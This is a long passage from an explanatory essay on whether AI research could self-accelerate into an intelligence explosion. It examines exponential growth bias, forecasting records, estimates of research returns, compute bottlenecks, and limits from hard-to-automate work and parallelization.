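Restating growth as decline can make people's estimates much more accurate. Timmers and Wagenaar did this by, for example, giving the land available per person instead of the number of people. About a quarter of the participants then extrapolated correctly, and the typical β rose from 0.2 to between 0.5 and 0.65. A second group was asked when a shrinking series would reach a given level. The right answer was always 1980, and even the upper-quartile answers were no later than 1982. The equivalent for AI would be to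 ask when the falling cost of a fixed task will reach a given price.

Calculating growth step by step also helps. Lammers and colleagues reminded people of the bias and had them calculate the growth at regular intervals over two weeks, according to a popular account of the pandemic research reposted on an actuaries' forum under the heading *Innumeracy*. Their estimates improved greatly, and their views on social distancing changed as well. In the 1970s studies, guessing intuitively one year at a time did not raise β, so the benefit presumably came from doing the calculations.

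The evidence on logarithmic charts is mixed. On such a chart, each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 participants predicted the growth of an epidemic. They underestimated it most when the axis was linear and the epidemic was well advanced, while predictions from logarithmic charts were close to correct.

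However, Ryan and Evers (2021) showed people real case counts for four countries and asked for predictions up to ten days ahead. People who saw logarithmic charts predicted less accurately than those who saw linear ones, and considered the disease less dangerous. Iowa State University's *BBC discusses Bhattacharya paper* reports a warning from economists who also studied the bias that the straight line on a logarithmic chart may reinforce the impression that growth is linear. A logarithmic chart is probably best for checking whether a growth rate has changed, and a linear one for seeing how large the quantity will be.

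Education and experience offer limited protection. Schonger and Sele's participants were highly educated and knew about the bias, but 90% of those who read the 26% growth rate showed it anyway. In the 1975 experiments, experience mainly made people more willing to give large numbers, and didn't make them much more sensitive to how fast the series was growing.

### Did AI forecasters make the same mistake?

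In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that it had already reached 50.3% by June 2022. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the forecasters expected 57.1% for the same date, and the best model scored 67.5%.

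The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with subject specialists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. Participants predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median superforecaster said 2035, and the median AI specialist said 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%.

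In its 2025 follow-up, the Institute compared forecasts with results on the Olympiad question and three benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance and specialists 24.6%. The superforecasters' median date for Olympiad gold was 2035. In a separate study, the Institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected it after 2030, but a model had done so by April 2025. AI has since moved well beyond school contests in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth external force. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute described its million-dollar problem on those equations as apparently settled.

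These errors are large, and all are in the direction that exponential growth bias would produce. The MATH forecasts also resemble the laboratory results: they curved upwards over time, but not steeply enough. But the bias can't be the whole explanation. A benchmark score cannot pass 100%, so it does not compound for long, and forecasters had to guess how a rising input would affect the score. They also had to foresee new methods. Google's Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, had extra training on mathematical text and chose its answer by a vote among many attempts.

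Steinhardt's forecasters were slightly too optimistic about one benchmark, which tested whether image-recognition models could resist deliberately misleading images. They expected 70.4%, and the best model scored 66.6%. If their only mistake had been failing to grasp compounding, they should have guessed too low there too. Their record is a good reason to distrust a forecast of slow progress that rests only on fast progress feeling implausible. It does not justify multiplying the next prediction by a correction factor, especially as many forecasters have since revised their expectations.

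### Exponentials that stopped

In laboratory studies, the experimenters stipulate that growth continues. Wagenaar and Timmers, for example, asked what value a series would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". Since something usually inhibits growth outside the laboratory, a person who instinctively expects a steep trend to slow down will look biased in the experiment, even though that instinct may serve them well in everyday life.

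A forecast of compounding growth can fail even when the arithmetic is right, because the growth rate can change. On 21 March 2020, the United States had about 25,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases, and the number was doubling in less than three days. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the entire population would have caught the virus by about the start of May. The country had confirmed about 1.1 million cases by then, because people stayed at home and officials closed schools and businesses.

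A more famous failed forecast dates from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. As Li and colleagues recount, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. When that day came, the world had a little over 8 billion people. The curve fitted the long record well, and there was a plausible feedback loop behind it, in which more people meant more technology and better technology fed more people. But the growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, largely because parents chose to have fewer children. Von Foerster and his colleagues could not have predicted from the earlier data when that change would come.

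Engineers have made the same mistake with their own products. The clock speed of processors, the number of basic steps they take each second, doubled roughly every two years through the 1990s. Around 2000 Intel expected its new design to reach 10 gigahertz, but the chips ran too hot, and in 2004 the company cancelled a 4-gigahertz version. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 gigahertz.

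But computing kept improving after clock speeds stalled in 2004. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip, and the number of transistors continued to grow. It would have been a mistake to take the stall as the end of progress. A long exponential often consists of many shorter curves, each of which levels off as another takes over, so the exhaustion of one method doesn't show that the overall trend is over.

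### Why early data cannot settle it

A curve that starts out exponential and then levels off is an S-curve. The simplest version, which Ord uses to describe how an intelligence explosion might end, adds one term to the exponential equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of the ceiling, the second term reduces the growth rate by only 1%. When A is half the ceiling, the growth rate has halved. If the opening example starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 1,000, the three ways of extending it compare as follows:

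| Years | Straight line | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 15 | 64 | 60 |
| 3 | 22 | 512 | 339 |
| 4 | 29 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 5 | 36 | 32,768 | 970 |

After a year, the exponential and the S-curve differ by less than 1%, and no measure of AI progress is that precise. By the fifth year, the exponential is more than 30 times as high as the S-curve. Raising the ceiling tenfold would change the first-year figure by about half a percent, so early measurements are almost useless for estimating the ceiling. That estimate has to come from other evidence, such as the physics of chips or a comparison with human learning.

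The table also shows that the S-curve objection settles little by itself. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that growth must stop somewhere, but with room for a 1,000-fold gain, the S-curve still reaches 339 after three years, about 15 times as high as the straight line. Sceptics and people who expect an explosion therefore both need reasons for their view of how far away the ceiling is.

A related problem is telling steady exponential growth from growth whose rate is rising. Li and colleagues calculate how quickly an observer could do this under very favourable conditions. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and each multiplies the quality of the software by the same factor. The average wait between improvements stays constant if progress is steady, but shrinks with each improvement if progress is accelerating. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows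 the starting pace, and knows exactly how strong any acceleration would be. The observer only has to decide which of the two cases is true, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

The examples use Chan and colleagues' figures, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. If each improvement adds 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before growth in the model becomes infinite. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs only nine, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two. If each improvement is tenfold, little more than a week remains.

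People misjudge compounding growth because the waits between improvements vary a great deal by chance, so a gradual shortening becomes visible only over many of them. The strength of the evidence grows roughly with n³ × ℓ², where n is the number of improvements so far and ℓ is how much each one speeds up the next, measured on a logarithmic scale. Many small steps therefore give far more warning than a few large ones. There would be less warning if improvements arrived mostly in big new models.

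Real observers would do worse. Li and colleagues think that someone who did not know the starting pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved it. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of observations can rule out a very weak acceleration. Observers also cannot see improvements directly, and even counting new ideas is hard. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error.

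Even if we were certain that progress was accelerating, the timing would remain uncertain. If each improvement is a doubling and every other number is known, the model's growth becomes infinite after 19 months on average, but the middle 90% of outcomes ranges from about 10 to 32 months. If a response takes a year to prepare, it must begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. In the example, the expected doubling time starts at 4.5 months, which is already too late to meet that standard.

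Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. The infinity is an artefact of their equations, and they prove that it disappears if there is a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it, which is consistent with Ord's argument about generation time. Their model also leaves out limits on compute and data. However, a real observer, unlike the one in their model, could look inside a laboratory and investigate what caused each improvement, and that evidence may be more informative than a longer chart.

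### The shape depends on the measure

Even with perfect data, two people can disagree about whether progress is exponential because they measure it differently. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, for example, every gain of 400 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so if its rating rises steadily, its odds grow exponentially.

Measures of reliability can be even more misleading. Suppose an AI completes 90% of tasks of a certain kind, then 99% a year later and 99.9% the year after that. A chart of its success rate would look like the top of an S-curve, with progress almost stopped. But the AI went from one failure in every 10 tasks to one in 100 and then one in 1,000, so a chart of the average time between failures would show exponential growth, tenfold each year, with no sign of slowing.

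Ord thinks the best-known measure of general AI progress, the time horizon, is somewhat like the time between failures. The evaluation organisation METR publishes time horizons, which give the length of task an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have grown exponentially or faster in recent years, but even an AI with an infinite time horizon might learn slowly from new experience or lack originality.

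If a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm, which means that switching between the two can neither create nor remove a true infinity. But growth that is faster than exponential on one scale can be a straight line or even a flattening curve on another, so anyone claiming that AI progress is accelerating needs to justify their choice of measure. For a software-driven intelligence explosion, the natural measure is how much useful research a fixed stock of chips can do, because that research feeds back into the next round of improvement. This is much harder to measure than a test score.

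### A reason to do the sum

Exponential growth bias is a fact about people, so it isn't evidence that AI will keep improving or that the loop will accelerate. Someone who rejects a fast takeoff because a 512-fold gain in three years sounds ridiculous has made the mistake that Wagenaar and Sagaria documented, and doing the calculation can correct it. But the objection that experiments need scarce chips is a claim about the world, and pointing out that humans are bad at exponentials doesn't answer it. Nor does that correct a believer who has calculated accurately from a growth rate that will not last. Either side can make the disagreement clearer by writing down the doubling time, the ceiling and whatever is supposed to slow the growth, because evidence can change those estimates.

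## Would diminishing returns or limited computing power stop the acceleration?

If AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would keep speeding up only if r, the returns to research effort, was above 1. AI doesn't yet do all this research, so nobody can measure r directly, and researchers estimate it from history. The history of other technologies seems at first to count against continued acceleration. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, examined fields such as computer chips, agriculture and drug development. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, each field needed substantially more research to keep progressing at the same rate.

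That finding alone doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because r depends on how much harder new ideas become to find. For computer chips, r was about 5 by Jones's figures, even though progress kept getting harder.

Bloom and colleagues measured research in dollars, which paid for equipment as well as people. In a software-driven AI loop, the equipment stays fixed and only the labour grows, so estimates based on dollars would overstate r.

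### Estimating r for AI

If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. For example, if efficiency doubles every six months and the number of researchers doubles every year, r is 2.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison for Forethought in 2025. They drew on OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For translation and the board game Go, it halved every four to six months. For language models, estimates of the halving time ranged from about eight months for training compute to 3.6 months for the price of running a model, and Eth and Davidson settled on six months for both. They measured effort by the number of human researchers in each field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*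 (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published figures and gives their estimates of r as 1 to 4.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), fitted Jones's research equation to three subfields of AI, using published papers to estimate how much research was done. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are wide, at 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision and 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

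Some other estimates are lower. Tadepalli lists one of 0.83 for computer chess, and his paper's own estimate, from October 2026, is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. His estimate is based mainly on how quickly models have become cheaper to run, whereas most earlier estimates use how quickly they have become cheaper to train. Running costs are the better measure here because they determine how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. Tadepalli estimates that running efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold. These rates are so close that a small error in either could move r across the threshold.

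### Papers and people are poor measures of effort

An ideal measure of research effort would include everyone whose work improved AI software, weighted by how much it helped. Paper counts do neither. A forgotten workshop paper counts as much as the one that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models. Ideas also cross between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that makes very deep networks easier to train and came largely from computer vision. A count of language papers misses that work, but a count that includes all vision papers adds much research that never helped a language model.

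Company headcounts have different faults, since they include lawyers and salespeople and leave out academics whose ideas the companies use. The choice of measure can easily double the estimate of r. For example, if efficiency doubles every eight months, r is 1.25 when the relevant effort is company staff, doubling every ten months, and 2.5 when it is a wider research community that doubles every 20 months. Chan and colleagues point out that leaving out a neighbouring field distorts the estimate unless research there has grown at the same rate as the research that was counted.

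The equation may also not hold during an intelligence explosion, when growth would be far faster than the few percent a year against which economists have tested it. Taken literally, it implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress instantly, but some problems can only be solved one after another.

These faults bias estimates of r in different directions. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise the estimates. Past growth in compute, however, probably makes the estimates too high.

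### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are the source of Chan and colleagues' example in which the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. Averaged across the three subfields, the estimates give a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so the gap between them is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For the pace to rise tenfold, quality has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and start with a doubling time of 4.5 months:

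4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that the loop starts at today's pace, and that research labour grows in proportion to software quality. It also assumes that r stays constant while quality improves about 500-fold, and that neither compute nor data limits progress.

The input value of 1.40 for λ looks odd, because it means that twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress, as if they helped one another more than they duplicated one another's work. Many models, including Tadepalli's, cap λ at 1. But this doesn't change the result very much. If λ is 1, and β is lowered to keep r at about 1.4, the same method gives 23 months instead of 17.

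The value of r matters much more. With λ at 1 and r at Tadepalli's 1.07, the tenfold increase takes about seven and a half years. With r just above 1, progress would accelerate, but on its own that wouldn't be enough for most people to call it an explosion. A large jump in pace on the day AI took over the research would shorten all of these times.

### What happens when chips count as an input

So far, the calculation has left out experiments, which take up much of AI researchers' time and need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models.

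If labour supplies a third of research effort and compute supplies two-thirds, r is lower for two reasons. First, the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, faster than the companies' staff, so total research effort has grown faster than headcount. Second, if the stock of chips stayed fixed during the feedback loop, only the labour third could grow, which divides the already reduced r by three.

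The result also depends on how fast software has been improving, and estimates of that vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The usual estimate for language models is threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives sixfold. The highest figures, 16- to 60-fold, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and describe how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less compute.

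With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, these rates imply the following values of r:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if only researchers count | r after allowing for compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 6-fold | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 16-fold | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| 60-fold | 4.8 | 1.3 |

Every value in the middle column is above 1, but only one in the last column is. Ho and Whitfill also found that allowing for compute in this way cuts their estimates by about a factor of three, which puts all their central values below 1.

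The 60-fold figure is a weak basis for optimism about the loop. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI analysis objected that the figure depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could easily match those with far less compute, so the comparison may exaggerate progress among the most efficient developers.

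### Can thinking replace experiments?

Dividing r by three is right only if extra thinking can partly make up for missing experiments, and it might do much better than that or hardly help at all. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a company can make up for scarce chips with enough thinking. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. The last column of the table assumes that σ is exactly 1.

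Imagine a laboratory whose research labour grows 100-fold while its chips stay the same. If labour and compute have equal weight, the standard formula for research effort is:

F = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is compute and L is labour, and both start at 1. At exactly 0 or 1 the formula needs its limiting form. This is how much research effort grows:

| σ | With 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
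|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 2 | 30-fold | 2,550-fold |

When σ is 0.5, adding researchers can never more than double research effort, because they would all be waiting for the same experiments to finish. When σ is 2, careful thought can replace many experiments, so effort grows without limit as the laboratory adds researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what explosive growth would require in each case for a loop with a fixed number of chips. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share must be above 1. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. That would imply that a human research team of constant size could have caused an explosion by itself, which they find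 fairly implausible.

### Two estimates that point opposite ways

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to price changes between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by giving each employee much more compute, then compute and researchers are probably easy to substitute for each other.

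Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, well above 1. On this reading limited compute would not prevent an explosion.

In their alternative version, they count experiments instead of raw computation, because they assume that researchers need tests at close to the size of the newest models. Computation became cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such test rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without the tests. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

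Neither figure deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. With another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, though the margin of error still includes values above 1.

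The two versions differ on whether useful experiments must get larger as frontier models do. If tests on small models reliably predict what will work on large ones, AI researchers could run a huge number of small tests on existing chips. But if many ideas can be judged only at full size, the researchers would have to wait for the few large tests that those chips can run.

Forethought responds to the compute objection that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms also make the newest models more advanced by the same proportion. If experiments have to keep up with those models, the number of useful experiments the chips can run does not increase.

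Even in the pessimistic version, the acceleration could continue if AI became better at learning from small tests. A company that can learn what it needs from experiments at a thousandth of full size can run 1,000 of them with the computing power needed for one large test. A one-time improvement of this kind wouldn't remove the bottleneck, but continued improvement could. Developers already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, so the idea isn't far-fetched, but nobody has shown that the method can keep improving fast enough.

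Even if σ is close to 0, limited compute would not stop progress, because companies keep buying chips and research effort could grow as fast as their supply of compute. Progress might still be very rapid by ordinary standards, but it wouldn't be a software-driven intelligence explosion, because its pace would depend on how quickly factories could make chips and companies could pay for them.

### Where did past gains come from?

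Estimates of r treat software progress as something researchers produce, but it may partly be a side effect of bigger computers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which ideas had made language models more efficient in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and removed modern improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute the models needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements less than doubled efficiency. The improvements also overlapped, so together they raised efficiency 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Even after adding generous estimates for innovations they couldn't test, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

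Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, their figure for training a notable model in 2023, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data multiplies this by another 3.7. These two changes account for more than ten of the nearly twelve doublings of efficiency in their reconstruction.

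If that is right, much of what looks like steady progress from new ideas came from one very good idea becoming more valuable as developers bought more chips. With compute held fixed, that part of the progress would stop. A new design as good as the transformer could still bring a large gain at the current scale, but it wouldn't keep becoming more valuable. Chan and colleagues accept that this effect probably makes existing estimates of r too high for a world with fixed compute.

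The 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before they answer, which have driven much of the progress since then.

Even if better models stopped requiring larger training runs, they might still require ever more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. A company could therefore keep its training runs the same size while using far more chips for the experiments that determine what goes into them. In a loop with fixed compute, the compute needed for those experiments is the constraint that matters.

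### Naam's case against an explosion

The most direct recent argument against a self-sustaining acceleration is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* by the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026). Naam agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects extremely fast progress. But he argues that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He says progress keeps getting harder and takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace.

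Naam's chart appears to draw on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who reach a milder conclusion. They define the loop's strength as the product of three quantities: the returns to research, the extra research effort that comes from a more capable model, and the extra capability that comes from better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

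They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They calculate that, if the returns to research have a value of 1, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point made research about 15% more productive. The best models gained 16 points over roughly the period since coding agents appeared. Anthropic's staff estimated that, by the end of that period, AI had made them about four times as productive, or 9% more productive per point. By this calculation, the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself.

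Uncertainty about how much AI helps researchers could explain most of the gap between 1.7 and Naam's five to ten. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. In a survey by METR, the evaluation organisation, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4-fold to twofold. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to only 2% to 4% a point, so the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which is close to Naam's range.

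One reply to Naam is that a loop that is weak today may get stronger. A small improvement to an AI that can barely write code adds almost nothing to research, but the same improvement could add a lot once AI runs whole projects. Cunningham and colleagues think each gain in capability already helps research more than it used to, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues, citing the same model, say that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold for such an acceleration.

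However, scarce compute makes it harder for the loop to reach that threshold. In one version of the model, the extra research effort from a point of capability equals AI labour's share of research spending multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, AI labour would need to take about half of all research spending for the loop to sustain itself, while at 0.15 even all of the spending would not quite be enough. These numbers come from older studies of different models, so they aren't conclusive, but they show why there might be no explosion even if AI does all the thinking, as long as experiments still take most of the money.

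*State of play of AI progress*, a critique of fast-takeoff forecasts in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, makes the related argument that companies would give customers much less compute if a little more for research could bring extremely rapid progress. The argument has some merit, but a company may serve customers now to pay for research chips later. It may also expect research compute to become far more valuable once AI can direct the experiments.

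Naam admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, is unsure whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become superhuman at most things soon even without one. He may be right about where AI ends up, but people would have much less time to prepare if the last stage of progress took one year instead of ten.

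### Experiments that would settle it

More statistical work on the same few companies is unlikely to resolve this. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. The share of runs that produce an explosion rises from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The share across all runs is 49%, but Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability, because the runs draw on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

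AI companies could supply much of this information without running new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they used to train their recent models, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. There are no public data on how much they spend on running AI systems as researchers.

A company could measure σ directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

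The survey would probably be too imprecise. In the formula with equal weights, doubling the labour raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if σ is 2, and managers can't guess accurately enough to distinguish the two. With 100 times the labour, research effort rises 2-fold if σ is 0.5 and 30-fold if σ is 2. No company could have tested such a large increase with human teams, but one could now try it by running many more AI agents on a fixed budget of experiments.

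A separate set of experiments would test whether small-scale results carry over to large models. A company could have AI researchers look for improvements using only small models, then try the best ones at several larger sizes. Whitfill and Wu's optimistic estimate would become more believable if the ranking of ideas stayed much the same, and their pessimistic one would if many of the winners were useless in large models. The final step requires nearly as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a handful of companies could do it, and outsiders would learn the results only if those companies published them or governments required them to.

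## Would hard-to-automate work, long training runs or missing data slow AI research?

Even at a company with all the chips it wanted, AI systems doing research could have to wait for a person to make a decision, for a training run to finish, or for data that nobody had collected. These delays matter little while people do most of the thinking, but they would matter much more once the rest of the work became fast.

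### What a slow tenth does

Suppose AI makes 90% of research work instantaneous and the remaining 10% takes exactly as long as before. A project that took 100 days now takes ten, so research goes ten times faster. It cannot go any faster than that, however good AI gets at the 90%. The general formula is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does it. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

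| Share AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 100-fold |

The same limit applies if we count people's hours instead of days, because a team freed from 90% of its work has ten times as many hours for the rest.

Hard-to-automate work is a weaker objection to a fast takeoff than it sounds. If a tenth of AI research could not be sped up, automating the rest could still make research up to ten times faster, which would easily count as an intelligence explosion. To rule one out, a sceptic has to argue that the slow part is much more than a tenth of the work, or that it stays the same size for so long that the speed-up fades.

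The speed-up would be dramatic, but it would wear off rather than become a runaway process, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If the slow tenth never shrinks, research effort stays at its new level and the pace of progress starts to fall. With the illustrative β of 0.4 from the earlier worked example, and starting from today's sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a tenfold jump in pace would fade back to today's rate after about 15 months. By then efficiency would have risen about 300-fold, which is a little over three years of progress at today's rate.

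The usual reply is that the slow part can shrink too. Each time it halves, the maximum speed-up doubles. If it halved three times, from 10% of the original work to 1.25%, the maximum would rise from 10-fold to 80-fold. If it stopped shrinking at 2%, research could never go more than 50 times faster.

*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, published in July 2026 by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models this process for both software and hardware research. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, sufficiently fast automation in both areas could in principle trigger an intelligence explosion despite the bottlenecks. Davidson and Korinek also co-wrote that summary, but it is fairly cautious, adding that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold research back. The model therefore shows only that an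 explosion could happen despite the bottlenecks, and leaves open whether they would prevent one.

### How many researchers can work at once?

If AI could do all the work, a company would suddenly have an enormous research staff. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI agents used about 500,000 on research tasks that lasted up to eight hours, which implies a staff of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of people the leading companies employ.

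The economist Phil Trammell doubts that a company could make good use of so many. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) contrasts research with manufacturing. Two factories that make the same robot produce twice as many robots as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one useful paper. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and then combine the results.

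In the standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by the same proportion no matter how many there are already. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

He therefore proposes that a company's useful research effort equals either the research labour and equipment it has or the amount it can coordinate with its current methods, whichever is smaller. If a company has 20 million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000, better software that gives it 40 million adds nothing. It needs better ways of working in parallel, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once, or software for managing teams of AI agents.

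If those methods improve at least as fast as research labour grows, the standard prediction of an explosion holds. If they improve more slowly than research labour grows but faster than the technology, the explosion is slower. If they can only keep up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but not continually.

Some of the work cannot be divided, because experiments contain long chains of calculation in which each step depends on the result of the one before. A company with more chips can run more chains at once, but only faster chips or better methods reduce the time each chain takes.

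AIs doing research should be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know and can share code and experimental records immediately. But copies share blind spots. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than 100 copies of Einstein would have. He thinks that automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, and that hardly anyone has studied how much coordination problems would delay it. Researchers could test this by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

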